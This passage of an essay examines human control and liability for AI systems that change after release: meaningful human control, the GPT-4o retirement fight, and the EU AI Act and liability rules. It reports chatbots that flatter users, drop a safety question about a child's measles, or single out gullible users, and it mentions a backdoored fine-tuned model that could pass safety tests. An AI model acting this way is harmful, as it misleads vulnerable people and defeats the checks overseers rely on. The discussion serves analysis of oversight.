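Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to prevent such gaps in advance, by designing systems that stay under "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In the version they use, which Santoni de Sio developed with van den Hoven, control has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
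- **Tracing.** For each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what it can and can't do, knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

"System" here includes the people and the organisation as well as the software, so the software doesn't have to understand anyone's reasons if staff can notice a problem and correct it.

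Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's main example is a crash in which an Uber test car, driving itself with an operator on board, killed a pedestrian. The legal process focused on the operator, who could have intervened. But the car was also serving the aims of Uber, which wanted to test unfinished features on public roads, and of the Arizona authorities, who wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber and the authorities share some moral responsibility and owe the public an explanation.

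In the measles case, the chatbot fails the tracking condition because training on ratings replaced the relevant reason for asking about vaccination, the risk to the child, with the parent's annoyance. Staff could restore that reason by reading the conversations, but only if they had time before the next release.

Tracing requires at least one person who has both the understanding and the ability to act on it. Even a company full of capable people can fail this condition if those who sense a problem don't decide on the launch. A company could meet it by giving a named person the power to stop a release, and enough time and information to use it. This would be difficult with a new version every five hours, unless the person approves the process and its automatic limits in advance.

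In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that learning systems able to reprogram themselves may be incompatible with the standard if no one can show that the changes follow the reasons of designers, regulators and users. An agent that writes its own tools could fall into this group, though less clearly if someone reviews each tool before the agent uses it.

The standard also doesn't specify whose reasons count. A mother, her child, a doctor and the company may want different things from the same answer. A system that perfectly tracked the company's commercial reasons would be under the company's control, but it might not be good for the family.

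### What a company can still change

A company's control depends largely on whether it still runs the model. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can restore earlier weights for everyone within about a day, as it did in April 2025, if it has kept a suitable version. But this doesn't undo other changes. Any memories the faulty version stored about users would remain, as would the ratings it collected, which could influence the next round of training unless someone removes them.

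Changing a model's instructions is faster than retraining it, but works better for problems that came from the instructions, like Grok's in July 2025, than for habits in the weights. A company can also send certain conversations to a different model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that in September 2025, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch from the model a user had picked to another in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. This protects users from a model's known weaknesses without retraining it, but it overrides their choice.

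Users have the most direct control over stored memory, since they can delete it or turn it off. The company can limit what the product saves and reword the model's instructions for using a profile. An agent's owner can restore an earlier set of notes and tools if someone kept a copy. If a customer's agent wrote the notes on the customer's own computer, the company that trained the model may have no access to them.

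Fine-tuning services fall in between, because the company keeps the model that a customer fine-tunes through its API. It can screen the training examples, test whether the model complies with harmful requests and refuse to run it, although a model with a hidden trigger like the one Qi and colleagues planted could pass such a test. The company can also end the service. Fine-tuned versions of the models that OpenAI is withdrawing shut down on the same dates as the originals, so a customer may lose a version that worked well.

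These controls stop working once a company publishes a model's weights. It can still release a safer version, change the licence or take down the file, but it can't recall the copies people have already made, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain those copies on whatever they like. The company therefore makes the important decision about control before release.

### The fight over GPT-4o

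Users can also limit what a company does with its own model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with no transition period. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Sam Altman's responses. On 8 August, after a wave of complaints, he wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said that Plus subscribers would get it back. Four days later he announced that all paid users had it, and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it.

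In response to the protests, OpenAI reversed its decision to move people off GPT-4o, although it had acknowledged the week before that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Control over a released model therefore depends partly on whether its users will accept corrections.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Posts that complained about losing a choice were more likely to mention users' rights, and Lai concludes that the forced switch helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people often write more dramatically in public than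 elsewhere.

OpenAI tried again five months later, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It wrote that only 0.1% of users were by then choosing GPT-4o each day, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so if the figure is a share of all users, it understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. It would also amount to hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

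OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the protest movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that OpenAI had broken its promise of plenty of notice. Software developers got three months' notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that on 18 November 2025 the company told them it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, a version for developers, on 17 February 2026. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

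GPT-4o disappeared in stages. OpenAI kept older, dated versions available to developers, but Wu notes that the newest dates from November 2024. The later versions that ChatGPT users had in 2025 had no dated copy. OpenAI scheduled the oldest version, from May 2024, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and a thread on its developer forum gives 14 January 2027 as a shutdown date for GPT-4o.

One critic in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* saw the campaign to keep GPT-4o as evidence against the model, arguing that it had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it led them to resist its retirement. Carroll and colleagues raised the same difficulty about AI that changes what people want, but it doesn't answer every complaint. Someone who spent months building a workflow around GPT-4o lost something when it was retired, whether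 or not the model had flattered them.

Some supporters of GPT-4o now want OpenAI to publish the model's weights. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked for this in February and cited Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its own retired models. Preserving weights privately is a much smaller step than publishing them, because the company can still decide who uses them. QbitAI's Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) says one supporter proposed in October that OpenAI release only the finished model and keep its training data and methods secret.

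The comparison leaves out that people could keep changing the model after its release. Anyone with the weights could train GPT-4o to be more flattering or remove its remaining safety training, and OpenAI could no longer roll back the model, redirect sensitive conversations or read them for signs of harm. Users who miss the model would be safe from another withdrawal, but nobody could correct it for everyone again.

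### EU rules on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems that change after release. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy, infers how to produce its outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition also covers systems with fixed weights.

The Act's specific rules on continued learning apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for sorting job applicants, grading students or deciding who gets credit, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. Article 15 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put their name on them, to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose a hiring program retrains on the people managers choose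 to hire. If managers mostly interview the applicants it ranks highest, its bias helps determine who gets hired, and the new data then seem to confirm its rankings.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count, even if the system makes them by learning. A hiring program could keep adjusting to new job titles under a documented plan, but it would probably need a new assessment if the provider let it start judging applicants' personalities.

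These rules do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Under the EU AI Act, a chatbot is not high-risk just because millions of people use it. But if an employer adapts one to rank applicants, Article 25 can make the employer the provider, with a provider's duties. Articles 15 and 43 apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't protect someone who asks ChatGPT about a child's rash, even if the kind of feedback loop Article 15 describes has shaped the answer.

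Other parts of the Act do apply to chatbots. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Those that train general-purpose models must keep the technical documentation up to date and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce serious risks. Article 5 bans AI that exploits people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if it distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect, whether or not it is their objective, so a company could break it without meaning to. Williams and colleagues' chatbots, which learned to single out gullible users, come close to what Article 5 describes, but gullibility is not one of the weaknesses it lists.

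### Who pays for the harm?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet, such as chatbots. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was at fault.

Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The directive's introductory text goes further, saying that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the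 harm that behaviour causes.

In law, this comes close to directly rejecting Matthias's conclusion. One defence still reflects part of his argument. A company isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. It isn't enough that the company itself didn't know about the defect. EU countries can restrict this defence.

The directive would not settle the measles case. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a child with measles complications could qualify, but a person persuaded by a flattering chatbot not to apologise could not. It is less clear whether bad advice makes software defective. The directive's introductory text excludes information from what counts as a product, and in 2021 the EU's highest court ruled under the old directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper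 a defective product. A court might treat a chatbot's answer the same way, or it might find that a program trained to leave out a safety question has a design fault. The second finding seems to describe better what went wrong.

This protection is weaker for models with published weights, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist retrains an open model and gives it away, an injured user may have nobody to sue. A company that builds the same model into a product it sells is liable for the product.

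Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting too much from liability. A liability rule can compensate a family without establishing who acted wrongly, and a rich company may find it cheaper to pay than to change. Liability also doesn't address risky conduct that causes no provable harm.

### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law has a more developed version of the idea in Article 43. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

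A program that looks for strokes on brain scans might have a plan that allows retraining on scans from new hospitals if its accuracy stays above a set level. The plan would not let the manufacturer start selling the program as a tumour detector.

A chatbot company could voluntarily adopt the same discipline. It might commit to retraining on user ratings only if scores for sycophancy, harmful compliance and the treatment of vulnerable users stay within published limits, and to restoring the earlier version if they don't. Such a plan would be harder to write than one for a stroke detector, which has one job and can be checked against later diagnoses, and it would cover only the harms that someone had thought to measure.

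| Rule | What it requires or allows when a system changes | When it applies | Does it reach an ordinary chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers must limit harmful feedback loops | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only in a high-risk use |
| AI Act, Article 43 | Providers must reassess after a substantial change they had not planned | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only in a high-risk use |
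| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers stay liable for defects from learning and updates they control | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Yes, but its application to bad advice is uncertain |
| US change plans for medical devices | Manufacturers may make changes the FDA has approved in advance | Already in force | No, unless the company markets it for a medical purpose |

In the United States, courts may decide much of what chatbot companies owe their users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that private plaintiffs brought five more complaints that week. Many of the states' claims resemble claims Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. The eight complaints share large identical passages, but the states filed them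 separately, so different courts could reach different conclusions about the same product.
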